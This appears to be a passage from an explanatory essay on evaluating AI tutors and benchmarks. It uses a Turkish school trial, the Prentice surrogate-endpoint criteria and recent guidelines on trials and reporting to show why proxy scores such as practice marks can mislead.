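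- The GPT Tutor group had the same model with extra instructions. Teachers supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the instructions told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

A designer following the six steps could have written this claim: "For students at this school, practising with the AI tutor raises marks on a later exam without AI, compared with practising from books and notes." The practice marks support this claim only if several steps hold. The last row of the table covers a wider claim that a school would probably also care about.

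| Step | Result that would refute it | What the trial found |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor caused the higher practice marks | The groups already differed in ability | Previous grades averaged 0.81 or 0.82 in all three groups |
| Students worked out the answers themselves | Students mostly asked for the answer | Most did this with GPT Base, and fewer with GPT Tutor |
| The skill carries over to working alone | Exam marks no higher than the control group's | Neither AI group had higher exam marks |
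| The learning lasts | No advantage weeks later | Nobody tested this |

One good baseline that ought to fail is a student who copies the chatbot's answers without thinking. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. The control group's average practice mark was 28%. Graders used a marking scheme for the students' work, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that copying could score higher than working with a textbook.

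The next table gives average marks out of 100. Each AI group's figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tutor.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and left exam marks almost unchanged. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam from a loss of 2.9 marks to a gain of 2.1, so the tutor may have helped or harmed slightly.

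GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them avoid the work. Bastani and colleagues think avoiding the work was the main cause. When GPT Base made more logical errors on a practice problem, students' practice marks fell further, but they did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. If they had studied the faulty solutions, some of the errors should have reappeared on the exam. This evidence is only suggestive, because the estimate is imprecise and there was a weak sign that arithmetic errors did carry over.

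Asking the students how they had done would have given the wrong answer. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam.

### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers often have to decide whether a proxy, which they call a surrogate endpoint, can replace an outcome. Healthcare Economist's *Surrogate Outcomes and the Prentice Criteria* (2019) explains that a cancer trial may measure how long the disease takes to progress, because measuring survival can take too long and cost too much.

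Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, write *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment. With these letters, Prentice's main condition is

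P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

In other words, once a person's proxy score is known, learning which treatment they had doesn't change the prediction of their outcome. In an AI evaluation, the treatment *Z* is the system the person used, or the lack of one.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome and still fail this condition. Suppose 100 students practise alone, another 100 practise with AI, and all of them then take an exam without AI.

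| Practice mark | Alone: students | Alone: passed exam | With AI: students | With AI: passed exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 24 | 70 | 28 |
| Low | 70 | 14 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 100 | 31 |

In both groups, students with high practice marks are much more likely to pass. Across all 200 students, 52% of those with high marks pass, compared with 17% of those with low marks. Yet AI raises the number of high marks from 30 to 70 and lowers the number of passes from 38 to 31. The condition fails because 80% of students with high marks pass if they practised alone, but only 40% do if they used AI. If AI users with high and low marks had passed at the same rates as their counterparts who practised alone, 70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 = 62 of them would have passed.

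Something similar probably happened in Turkey. Previous grades strongly predicted both practice and exam marks, so students who did well in practice very likely tended to do well on the exam. But GPT Tutor more than doubled the average practice mark without improving exam marks. Practice marks may be a good proxy for learning when a school compares two textbooks, but a poor one for comparing a textbook with a chatbot that can answer the questions.

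To check the condition, the researcher needs the true outcome for many people and estimates precise enough to show that the system makes no further difference once the proxy is known. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify, and that they match his definition only when the outcomes have two possible values, such as pass and fail.

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, questions whether meeting the condition is enough. Suppose, for example, that practice marks of 0, 4 and 10 give students a 20%, 60% and 80% chance of passing, whichever tutor they use. With one tutor, everyone gets 4 and 60% pass. With another, half get 0 and half get 10, so the average is 5 but only 50% pass. The condition holds, but comparing average practice marks would favour the worse tutor.

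### Guidelines for randomised trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules from medicine, economics and other fields into 33 guidelines based on five principles. Under these principles, a trial should measure the right outcome, show that AI caused the difference, state which people and settings the result applies to, use sound statistics, and let outsiders check the work. Doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. If the Turkish trial had recorded only practice marks, even perfect randomisation would not have revealed the harm.

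Some of the guidelines deal with problems more common in trials of AI than in trials of drugs. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot or get help from a classmate who has one, and a developer may update the model halfway through. Researchers should monitor what people use, assign whole groups to the same condition when members could share access, and keep the same version of the model throughout. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, and staff watched to make sure nobody opened other websites.

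The guidelines include a sentence template for claims, which would read roughly like this for GPT Base: "At one Turkish high school, assigning classes to GPT Base changed marks on an exam without AI by an estimated −5.4 out of 100 (interval −9.7 to −1.1), compared with practising from books and notes, over four sessions in one term; extending this to other schools or chatbots requires more evidence." A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the trial supports.

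Under the guidelines, new claims about AI's effects should have a *p*-value below 0.005, rather than the 0.05 many researchers accept. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI made no difference. GPT Base's exam result has a *p*-value of roughly 0.015, judging by its standard error, so it would miss the stricter threshold. With the same estimated effect, about a third more classes would have been enough to meet it. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires larger, slower trials. A school deciding whether to give students a chatbot might reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm.

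The guidelines also set out four levels of openness: disclosing the work done, sharing the data and code, having an independent party verify them, and seeing whether others can repeat the findings. The guidelines cite a large study of the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. This is a reason to trust the direction of a single trial's result more than its size.

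Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research. Their authors acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet them.

### Reporting results that others can check

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published benchmark results into standard records. Each card identifies the exact version of the test, the section and the metric behind a score. For example, the card for "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" shows that 0.994 is the model's accuracy on one section of a benchmark called MATH-500.

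The researchers applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. Of these scores, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a missing detail about the set-up can matter.

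A complete card makes it easier to see what a score measured, but it doesn't test the larger claim. Even a perfect card for GPT Tutor's practice marks would mislead a school that didn't also see the exam marks.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish each question, the model's response and its mark, and the test conditions. Two models can both score 80% even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other fails every question with large numbers. Researchers also can't tell from the total whether a rise came from better reasoning, leaked questions or a faulty answer key. OpenAI found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified only by examining individual problems. Similarly, researchers can't check Prentice's condition from group averages, because they need each person's proxy score and outcome.

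OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions, was built to show that publishing questions and responses is practical. One objection is that publishing questions makes contamination more likely. A designer can reduce this risk by releasing questions that models have probably already seen and keeping a fresh set private. Publishing the responses also takes work, although every benchmark run already produces them. Records of real students or patients need more protection, so sharing them may be impossible without removing details that other researchers would want.

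### The cost and speed of direct measurement

Direct measurement is slow. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, students used GPT-4 in autumn 2023. The researchers posted their paper in July 2024, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025, by which time much stronger models had appeared. The trial also needed 52 laptops, full-time technical support and a team of independent graders, while a developer can run a benchmark without recruiting anyone.

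Some findings outlast the model tested, though. Both tutors used the same version of GPT-4, so the difference between them came from the instructions and the teachers' material. A newer model would presumably be right more than 51% of the time, which would raise practice marks further but also make copying more tempting. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, July 2026) reported a similar pattern. A newer chatbot might also teach much better, but practice marks alone couldn't show that.

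A designer can save time by preparing the exams, marking scheme and recruitment before a new model arrives, then repeating the same trial with each version. The sample can be small if the aim is only to detect a large gap. About 100 cases are enough to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to within 5. METR needed only four maintainers to find that roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests weren't ready to merge. Small differences and rare harms need much larger samples, as the Penda trial showed.

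Records from systems already in use can be a cheaper source of evidence, but they are easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses driverless cars. Suppose one company reports 10 crashes over one million miles and another reports 20 over four million. The second company has more crashes but half the crash rate. Even comparing the rates would be unfair if the second company's cars drove only in dry weather.

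Lin and colleagues recommend writing an "evaluation contract" before ranking systems, which states the capability, outcome, amount of use, conditions, data source and comparison. They cite a study that did some of this by comparing 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. But because severe crashes are so rare, showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles, and developers will still need proxies for the worst outcomes.

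### When a ranking is enough

A benchmark that overstates every model's ability by the same amount still ranks the models correctly, and developers often need only a ranking. Nobody could run a school trial for every small change to a model. Desai and colleagues also found agreement among capability benchmarks, which suggests that their rankings aren't arbitrary. But those rankings may not match a ranking by benefit. In the Oxford trial, exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with a chatbot's help.

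In the Turkish trial, students using GPT Tutor scored higher than those using GPT Base, both in practice and on the exam. In practice, both groups scored well above the control group, which used books and notes. But on the exam, the GPT Tutor group only matched the control group, and the GPT Base group scored lowest. The practice marks could therefore have helped a school that had already decided to buy one of the tutors, but they would have misled a school still deciding whether to buy either.

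A designer can therefore use a quick benchmark to choose a few candidates, then measure the outcome for those candidates and for people without AI. But the benchmark may eliminate the best system, just as selecting for forecasting accuracy would have eliminated the orbit network that represented force. To check for this, the designer can include one low-ranked system in the direct test. If it does as well as the top-ranked ones, the designer has reason to doubt the benchmark's ranking.
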